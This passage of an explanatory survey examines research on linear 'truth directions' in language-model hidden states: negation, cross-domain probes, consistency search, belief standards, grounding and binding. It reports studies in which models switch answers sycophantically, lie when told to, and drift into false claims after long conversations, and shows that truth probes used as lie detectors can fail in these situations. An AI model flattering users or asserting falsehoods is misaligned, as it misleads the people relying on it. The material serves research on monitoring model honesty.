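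The shift alone doesn't prove that the models computed the meaning of "not an amphibian", because a "not" that merely weakened the link to "frog" would have the same effect. However, Zhou and colleagues also examined what attention in the middle layers contributed to the answer in two of the models. In more than 80% of examples, they found evidence that it promoted concepts matching the negated phrase, as "solid" matches "not gas". We would expect this if the models were computing a new feature for the phrase.

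Attention in later layers then promoted the related but wrong answer. When the researchers stopped the last token from using information from the rest of the sentence in those layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. These figures use the best starting layer for each model, so the gain would be somewhat smaller on new data, and accuracy remained far below that on affirmative sentences. Still, the experiment shows that relatedness can override a correct computation the model has already carried out. A snapshot of the middle layers could therefore be more accurate than the model's answer.

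### Truth in different domains

Sentences about cities represent only a small part of what can be true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a truth direction learned from one kind of statement works on others. They used five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as a conclusion that follows from two premises;
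- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on any of the five generalised well to the others. This is much broader than relatedness between cities and countries. The shared direction can't simply represent what happened in the world, because the One Ring is fictional. It seems closer to representing whether a statement is correct by the standards that apply to it.

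The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of only about 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question, then told it that the user was an expert who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled true ones as lies.

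The second dataset's labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored an AUROC near 0 on it, while one that tracked whether a statement met the user's expectation should have scored near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither reliably once the prompt had changed the situation.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets, and it did well on every one. They conclude that the models already had a general truth direction, which training on one domain had failed to find. If so, models have a spectrum of truth directions, some shared by all domains, some by a few and some specific to one.

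However, the general direction doesn't measure literal truth. On the dataset with the dishonest person, it must score true statements as lies. If e is +1 when the user expects true statements and −1 when the user expects false ones, the label is truth multiplied by e. This is another product, and a linear probe can read it only if the model has computed it or if each domain has its own features that the probe can combine. Ying and colleagues suggest the second possibility. A truth space should record what is true, but one built on this direction would record whether an answer meets the user's expectations.

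They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of the test domain's own probe. The comparison had to give more weight to directions in which the test data varied, as in

wₐᵀ Σ w_b / √[(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ)(w_bᵀ Σ w_b)]

where wₐ and w_b are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the differences in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Like the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, it shows that the raw angle between two directions can mislead. But the formula is also exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the test domain's own probe is nearly perfect, a probe whose scores correlate with it will naturally do well. The result is useful for comparing probes but doesn't explain why the domains share a direction.

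If a model's output depends on its general truth direction, steering along that direction should favour correct answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

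These effects are small, and the comparison favours the specific directions, because many of them came from datasets of facts, while the general one also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. Still, a direction can evidently detect truth in every domain without being one the model uses to produce true answers.

The truth direction can even vary within one chain of reasoning. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looked for a signal that would predict, before the answer appeared, whether it would be correct. The signal was mixed up with the type of reasoning step, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. The paper suggests that truth may be encoded linearly within each type of step but not across all types.

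### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Most training text has no label marking it as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to represent the difference. One possible reason is that true sentences tend to occur near other true ones, and false sentences near other false ones. A model that represents whether the text so far is true can then predict the next statement better.

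Suppose half of all texts come from careful writers, whose statements are true 90% of the time, and half from careless writers, whose statements are true 30% of the time. The first statement in a text then has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, the writer is probably careful, and the chance that the next statement is true rises to 75%. If it is false, that chance falls to 37.5%. A model that has read "Paris is in Australia" should therefore be less confident that "Tokyo is in" continues with "Japan". It can make this adjustment only if something in its hidden states distinguishes the false statement from a true one.

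The adjustment is useful whatever the next statement is about, so training would favour a single feature for many subjects over a separate one for each. A direction would suit this role because the matrices in later layers can read it in one step. Ying and colleagues say that *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows that a linear encoding of truth does emerge under simplified assumptions, but that whether it generalises across several relations remains an open question.

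This incentive doesn't always lead the model to compute b·p. In text without negations, relatedness identifies the careless writer as well as truth does, so only passages with negated statements reward the model for computing the product. This might help explain why relatedness appears in earlier layers and why some models before post-training still answered according to it, although none of these experiments tested the connection.

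### Whether unfamiliar facts need more dimensions

If a model represented truth along one direction, a full linear probe could do no better than that direction. Vicidomini compared the two, using pairs of affirmative statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The single direction was the one along which the hidden states of the paired statements differed most. The full probe could combine all dimensions and learn from the labels. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results were:

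| Statements | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini interprets the gap as a measure of how many dimensions truth takes up, and argues that it takes up fewer for facts the model knows. The difference between the first two gaps is too small to be strong evidence for this, especially with only 45 pairs in one set. The third gap is much larger, which supports the different conclusion that no single direction fits a mixture of subjects well. This agrees with Ying and colleagues, who found domain-specific directions.

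Vicidomini also compared models by the share of 200 facts from the more obscure dataset that each could produce. Within a family of models, the gap is supposed to shrink as the share grows. It does so in some cases but not in others:

| Family | Models compared | Facts produced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B and 3B | 36% and 42% | 0.141 and 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B and 1.5B | 28% and 32% | 0.057 and 0.062 |
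| Granite | 1B and 3B | 26% and 34% | 0.144 and 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 2B | before and after post-training | 36% and 34% | 0.098 and 0.007 |

The evidence for a link between knowledge and dimensionality is therefore mixed. The link may not concern truth, because all the paired statements are affirmative and a direction that encodes only relatedness would separate them equally well. In the same study's test on negated facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.079, which suggests that it mostly measured relatedness.

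The token at which the hidden state is read matters for any experiment of this kind. Vicidomini read it at a full stop after the statement, so that the last token was the same in both sentences. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then seemed to need only one direction. Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the answer word, which affects the hidden state before the model has computed anything.

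### Truth as a path through the layers

In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state of "Paris is not in Australia" probably starts on the false side of a probe trained on affirmative sentences and ends on the true side. A single layer shows only one point on this path. Damirchi and colleagues therefore looked for correctness in the whole path. For each token, they took the change from one layer to the next,

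Δh_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

and gave the sequence of changes to a small recurrent network, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Its task was to decide whether the answer attached to a question was the right one. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on eight others.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this classifier transferred better on average than a middle-layer linear probe, whichever dataset they were trained on. After training on difficult science questions, for example, it averaged 79% accuracy on the other datasets, compared with 70% for the probe. Its accuracy fell to 70% when it was restricted to a single layer and to 74% when it was restricted to the last token, so it used information from many layers and tokens.

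The changes themselves seem less important. When the researchers gave the same network the hidden states instead, it did better with two of the three training sets, reaching 84% with the difficult science questions. It did worse with the third, scoring 70% compared with 77% for the changes. The two inputs contain nearly the same information, because adding up the changes gives each hidden state minus the token's starting vector. Most of the advantage therefore probably comes from using the whole path and a nonlinear classifier.

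Vicidomini found much less benefit from combining layers. Using all layers changed the AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.019 compared with the best single layer. Vicidomini used only the last token and compared true with false statements, whereas Damirchi and colleagues used every token and compared right with wrong answers. The right answer to a question is often also the one most closely related to it, so their classifier may have learned to detect relatedness. Testing it on the four statements about Paris would show whether the path adds information about truth, because the most closely related country is the wrong answer in half of them.

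## Whose truth the geometry records

A probe can handle negation perfectly and still not record what is true. Its signal could follow any of four things:

- how the world is;
- what the model takes to be so;
- what a speaker in the text would sincerely say;
- what answer the situation calls for.

These normally agree on plain statements such as "Paris is in France", so experiments with plain statements can't tell them apart. A popular misconception inside a role-play can. Take the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the capital is Canberra). In one role-play, a model that knows better plays a tourist who believes the statement, and the user wants it to stay in character. In another, a model that has absorbed the misconception plays a geography teacher who knows better, in a game where every answer must be wrong. A signal would then mark the statement as follows:

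| What the signal follows | Informed model, mistaken tourist | Mistaken model, teacher in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The world | False | False |
| The model | False | True |
| The speaker | True | False |
| The expected answer | True | True |

Every row is different, so using both role-plays would let us identify what the signal follows. Ying and colleagues' results on sycophantic lying already suggest that a direction fitted to many datasets can follow the expected answer.

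### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested truth directions in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A linear probe learned to separate right from wrong answers using the hidden state at the answer word, with no earlier conversation in the prompt. The researchers then put conversations before new questions and computed

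margin = Σ_q [s(q, right answer) − s(q, wrong answer)]

where s is the probe's score and q runs over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores wrong answers higher overall.

In one conversation, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, and in one the model said that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way. Both flips also occurred in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

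Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must still have used the right answers to avoid them so consistently. The probe had therefore learned something closer to which answer was expected than to which was true.

### Conversations that flip the answers

To fix this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the real answer as correct. A probe that followed the expected answer would fail on the opposite-day examples. They then applied this more robust probe to two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a user talks with a model about its consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

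The direction still separated right from wrong answers to general questions after both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), it flipped, so that the wrong answers scored higher. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
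|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The right answers about a model's consciousness are debatable. The chakra results are clearer, and the researchers chose that conversation partly for this reason.

The researchers inserted both conversations as finished texts, as though Gemma had written them. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the direction flipped in much the same way. The 12-billion-weight version of the model showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. Larger models may be more prone to such changes, although the smallest one may just be worse at using a long context.

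Fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its representations of the relevant answers barely changed. A story in which a language model with Gemma's own name becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. Reading unusual claims is therefore not enough to cause a large change, and it seems to matter whether the model appears to have made the claims itself.

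### Changed belief, changed role or a bad probe

These results could mean that the model's beliefs changed, that it took on a role, or that the probe never measured belief. A lasting change is the least likely explanation, because the weights stay fixed during a conversation and still hold whatever the model learned about chakras in training. The representations also change back quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. In another test, after the chakra conversation, a user told the model that it had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its answers. After a reply criticising those answers, the margin moved a good part of the way back, though not above zero.

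Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour the role explanation. But if they are right, the probe is also a bad measure of belief, and the four targets show why their more robust training didn't prevent this. On opposite day, the assistant is only playing a game, so what it would sincerely say still agrees with the facts. The training examples therefore separated truth from the expected answer, but not from the speaker's view. A probe that followed the speaker's view would pass on opposite day and flip when the speaker came to believe in chakras, and this probe did both.

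A better test would train a probe on many conversations whose speakers hold false views on different subjects, with the correct answers as labels, and then try it on a new subject. If the probe still identified the correct answers, the model would be representing the truth while playing a role. If it failed, the model might still represent the truth in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

These experiments also don't show that the direction influences the model's answers, because they use hidden states from after the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the hidden state just before the answer along a direction that normally made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as intended.

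### Four standards for belief

We need to define what a model "takes to be so" before we can look for it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a representation is like a belief to the extent that it meets four standards, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because those beliefs should help explain why the model does so well. Truth directions meet this standard on simple facts. However, the test needs settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as what most Westerners believe or what is easy to verify online. The classifiers that failed on negation had this problem. Their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated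 statements to a set of common facts.

Coherence means that the representation should follow logic and classify different wordings of the same content the same way. If "Paris is in France" is classified as true, "Paris is not in France" should be classified as false. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should be classified alike. The evidence is mixed. The general truth direction handles negation, and Poulis and colleagues' probes worked on statements joined by "and" but did much worse on counting. Haller and colleagues found that unfamiliar wording made true and false statements harder to separate.

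Uniformity means one way of reading the representation should work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips between subjects as two ways of reading. By this standard, the direction in Gemma fails after the chakra conversation, because general facts and facts about chakras then have to be read in opposite ways. It does better without a conversation, and Ying and colleagues found good transfer between five different kinds of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also say uniformity is partly practical, because it depends on the available methods. If someone could predict when the direction flips, a reading that accounted for the flips might count as uniform.

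Use means that the model should rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Suppose it is raining and a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who wants to stay dry. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the model changes its answer to a true-or-false question, because pushing along a direction for the word "true" might also change that answer. Marks and Tegmark ran the true-or-false test, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that comprehensive tests of use don't yet exist.

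Truth directions therefore do best on accuracy and worst on uniformity across contexts and on use. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, but suggest that some stability within a single conversation may be a reasonable requirement. Gemma's representations of general facts would meet that requirement, but its representations of the topic under discussion would not.

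### Searching for truth by consistency

All the probes so far were trained on labels that people wrote, so they could have learned what people think is true instead of what the model represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by using contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

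CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself no longer separates them. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

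L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could get a loss of zero by assigning 0.5 to everything. With both terms, L is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, 1.45 if both are 0.9, which is contradictory, and 0.01 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves L unchanged, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five older models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

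When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model represented correct answers internally even when its output was wrong. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so it may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating false answers.

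In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object that consistency isn't unique to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so L is exactly 0, the best possible score under CCS, even though the probe detects only that property.

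The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe, because the hidden states may not contain the property in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many runs, the probe instead identified with 100% accuracy which of the two words the text contained.

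In a more realistic version, each prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers point out that it might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers about companies but performed well on other topics.

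Stricter consistency tests might eliminate the random words, but probably not Alice. The tourist who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia also believes that Canberra isn't, and will reason consistently from there. Models need to represent the views of many such speakers to predict what they write. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect more sophisticated searches for consistency to find the beliefs of simulated characters too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve CCS, also accepts that the most prominent feature left after removing the answer word may not be knowledge.

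Lampinen and colleagues tried CCS, which trains a probe without labels, on Gemma. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that identified right answers to general questions at least 90% of the time when no long conversation came first. After long conversations, many of these runs did worse than chance even on general questions, which the probe trained with labels had still handled well.

### Whether a model represents its own falsehoods as wrong

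A model that asserts a misconception might still represent it as false. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether this happens with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion weights on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

They compared linear probes with methods that use only the model's output. In the method called P(True), the researchers ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes". Semantic entropy measures how much several generated answers differ in meaning, since a model that keeps changing its answer is probably unsure. The AUROC for three of the models was:

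| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Across all 11 models, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97. The output-based methods do badly because a model can repeat a misconception with complete confidence. On three ordinary sets of questions, P(True) worked about as well for Qwen2-7B as the hidden states did, with an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 compared with 0.91–0.97. (The same comparison puts P(True) on TruthfulQA at only 0.48, so that figure is sensitive to the set-up, but both values are far below the probe's.)

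The geometry behind the probes is simple. Cho and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the few dimensions most closely related to the labels, and found that two to eight worked best. In that space, they could classify an answer by whether it lay closer to the average right answer or the average wrong one, and this worked about as well as a trained probe.

These results make it plausible, but don't prove, that models represent some of their own false statements as wrong. The researchers supplied both a right and a wrong answer to each question and read the hidden states while the model processed them, but they didn't single out the questions that the model itself got wrong. In a related experiment, 56% of Qwen2-7B's own answers were wrong, so there should be many questions that the model gets wrong and the probe gets right. But nobody has checked whether the probe is as accurate on the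 questions the model gets wrong as it is on the rest.

The probes may also have learned to recognise popular misconceptions instead of falsehoods. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA are typically things that many people say, and the right answers often contradict them. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation, and the probe still worked on paraphrases it hadn't seen, but paraphrasing a misconception doesn't remove it, so neither result rules out this explanation. Probes that had learned to detect misconceptions should do badly on ordinary questions, and these did. When trained only on TruthfulQA, they had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth dataset, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which means they usually ranked wrong answers as more truthful than right ones.

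Training on several datasets at once raised the average on the three datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models tested this way. These models therefore seem to have a signal for correctness that is broader than popular myths. The signal also has some influence on what they say. Steering Qwen2-7B towards "correct" reduced its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and steering the other way increased the rate to 61%, while random directions had almost no effect. The small improvement might suggest that the model lacks the right answers rather than failing to output them, but it isn't strong evidence, because steering along one direction at one layer is a crude way to elicit knowledge.

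### Why truth can't be in the vectors alone

Suppose that someone found a direction that perfectly followed what the model takes to be true. It would still not record the truth itself, for a reason that has nothing to do with probes:

1. A proposition is true only if the world is as the proposition describes it.
2. The world can change while a stored set of vectors stays the same.
3. Anything that can be read from the vectors alone, including a mark for truth, stays the same as long as they do.
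4. A proposition that the vectors correctly mark as true can therefore become false and still have the same mark.

Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 until September 2022, when the country restored the name Astana. A geometry saved in 2021 that correctly marked "The capital of Kazakhstan is called Nur-Sultan" as true would now be wrong, even though its numbers have not changed.

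One reply is to include a date in every proposition. "In 2021, the capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan" will always be true. This handles facts that change, but not texts that are wrong. Imagine two countries whose capitals have different names, but every available text gives the same name for both because the texts about one country are mistaken. A model trained on either set of texts would end up with the same vectors, but the proposition would be true in one case and false in the other. Dates therefore don't make truth a property of the vectors.

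Arithmetic is a partial exception, because no change in the world could make 37 + 15 equal anything but 52. But a model may still mark a wrong sum as correct.

This argument limits the third of the four claims, because a geometry can encode what a model treated as true, but whether that is true depends on something outside the geometry. The same argument applies to an encyclopedia or a person's memory, so it doesn't show that vectors store knowledge less well than pages do. It also doesn't count against models having beliefs, since beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that anything that represents truth must be able to assign a claim the wrong truth value.

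### Whether the vectors refer to anything

The example assumes that the model's vectors for "Kazakhstan" are about the country. If they aren't about anything, they can't be right or wrong. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate.

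An older thought experiment by Stevan Harnad shows the appeal of this view. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word they look up leads only to other unknown words, and nothing connects any of them to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't remove the difficulty. Unlike the shapes of written words, the positions of the vectors aren't arbitrary, but they still come from how words occur with other words.

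An arrangement of points doesn't determine what each point stands for. The positions of the four cities on a line fitted a wrong matching as well as the right one. An arrangement irregular enough to prevent such mistakes would still only show how the points relate to one another, so something else has to make one of them stand for Paris.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that the relevant one here is reference, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. In their view, the right causal history can provide this connection, and some language models have such a history. They consider the case strongest for models trained with human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also accept that some models can refer in limited domains without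 this feedback. They don't think a model needs images or a body, and they don't claim that models understand language or have any conception of truth.

Human feedback could help connect the model's vectors to the world, because raters who check answers against the facts provide a training signal other than the next word in a text. But raters also reward answers they like or expect, so the same training may also teach the model to represent the expected answer, which is what the first probe in Gemma detected.

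Herrmann and Levinstein mention two other replies to the sceptics. Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the mind or machine that uses it, to argue that models can refer. Most people who use the name "Kazakhstan" have never been there, and on this view they refer to the country because their use of the name goes back to people who had contact with it. A model trained on their texts could inherit the reference in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill instead emphasise the role a concept plays among other concepts inside the model.

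The dispute is unresolved, but the two replies have different consequences for the separation hypothesis. If meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts, a geometry that preserved those relations might preserve the meaning too. If reference comes from a shared history of using names, the words connect the vectors to the world. Someone who kept only the geometry would then need another way to establish which point stands for Kazakhstan.

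## What a truth space would have to contain

A map of concepts lacks more than a link between each point and the thing it stands for. We can find what else is missing by looking for pairs of claims that use the same concepts but needn't both be true. If nothing on the map distinguishes the two claims, a truth space would have to contain something that does.

### Roles

"Ann sued Bob" and "Bob sued Ann" use the same three concepts. If a representation adds the vectors for Ann, Bob and suing, both sentences get the same point, because the order of addition makes no difference. Giving every possible lawsuit its own point would avoid this, but lawsuits among 1,000 people would require 999,000 points for this relation alone.

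In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) showed how to build such points from reusable parts. He divides a structure into roles, such as plaintiff and defendant, and fillers, such as Ann and Bob, and gives each a vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, he takes their tensor product f ⊗ r, a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

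Suppose that Ann is (1, 2), Bob is (3, 1), plaintiff is (1, 1) and defendant is (1, −1). With a semicolon between the rows of a table, this gives

Ann ⊗ plaintiff = [1, 1; 2, 2]

Bob ⊗ defendant = [3, −3; 1, −1]

"Ann sued Bob" = [4, −2; 3, 1]

"Bob sued Ann" = [4, 2; 3, −1]

(The example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role.) The first column is (4, 3) in both sentences. This is Ann plus Bob, the sum we couldn't use to tell the sentences apart. The second column is Ann minus Bob in one sentence and Bob minus Ann in the other, so it records who sued whom. To find the plaintiff in "Ann sued Bob", we multiply each row by (1, 1) entry by entry, add the products and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The rows give (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for Ann.

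Smolensky proves that this recovery can be exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The simpler procedure in the example, which uses the role vectors themselves, makes errors unless they are perpendicular. If two role vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.1, looking up the plaintiff returns Ann plus a tenth of Bob.

A harder problem appears when a store has to hold several propositions. Smolensky represents "and" by addition, so "Ann sued Bob and Carl sued Dora" becomes

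(Ann + Carl) ⊗ plaintiff + (Bob + Dora) ⊗ defendant

"Ann sued Dora and Carl sued Bob" gives the same sum as "Ann sued Bob and Carl sued Dora". Smolensky points out that two-letter strings have the same problem, since ax and by together give the same sum as ay and bx. One solution is to keep a separate table for each proposition. Another is to bind the two people in each lawsuit directly to each other, because Ann ⊗ Bob + Carl ⊗ Dora differs from Ann ⊗ Dora + Carl ⊗ Bob. Adding the relation as a third factor would also distinguish suing from hiring, but if each vector has 100 numbers, a product of three has a million.

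Trained networks may use something similar. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a probe for a network that plays the board game Othello. The 64 squares are the roles, and the fillers are "empty", "current player" and "opponent". 67 vectors and a shared linear map cover 192 possible facts about the board. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) considers a version in which a linear transformation hides the tables, so they needn't be visible in the hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports evidence that sums of tensor products can approximate neural networks' representations. A good approximation would show that the structure is present, but not that the network uses it.

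### How language models bind facts in a text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found direct evidence that language models use a form of binding. They gave the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France.

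They propose that the model attaches the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. The hidden states for the k-th person e and the k-th country a are then roughly

f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where the f's represent the person and the country, and the b's represent the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag.

If this is right, exchanging the two people's tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to Alice's hidden state and subtracted it from Bob's. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Exchanging the countries' tags had almost the same effect. When they exchanged both, the pairs matched again and accuracy rose to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length had no effect.

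The tags aren't specific to people and countries. With three pairs, tags from the original task gave 88% accuracy and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 33% for guessing. But tags from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%, and one question-answering task used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found in nine models that retrieval by position works well for pairs at the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend more on other signals.

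A binding ID works only because each token has its own hidden state. Swapping the two people's tags doesn't change the sum of the four hidden states for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand, so averaging a sentence's hidden states into one point would lose this part of the binding. Storing that part would require several vectors per text. The tags also apply only to the current text. As Feng and Steinhardt point out, a model can't have stored in its weights where an invented Alice lives, so their results don't show how it binds facts learned in training.

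### Reading whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to turn hidden states into lists of propositions. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. The method has three steps:

1. At each token, linear probes check for a name, country, occupation or food from a fixed list.
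2. For each country, occupation or food, a similarity measure finds the name most strongly bound to it.
3. The method combines the two into a proposition, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

The researchers found the measure by erasing the binding between two pairs in the model's hidden states and looking for small changes that restored it. They found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap one person's binding with another's.

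They trained the probes on simple English templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations as well. The table gives the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the probes' list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the probes' list has five of the six correct propositions and one incorrect one, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
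|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates with "Always answer the opposite" | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.68 | 0.00 |

In the last two rows, the hidden states kept the facts stated in the text even when the model's answers were wrong. The probes detect what the text states, whether or not it is true in the world. But all six propositions were right for only 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations.

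The method can't yet distinguish "Ann sued Bob" from "Bob sued Ann", because its measure of how strongly two names are bound is symmetric. It could identify the two parties but not which one sued. This doesn't matter for people and countries, because only the person can live in the country. The probes also assign the relation based on the type of attribute, so for "Carol fled Italy" they would presumably output LivesIn(Carol, Italy). Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to future work.

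### Whether the structure has to be symbolic

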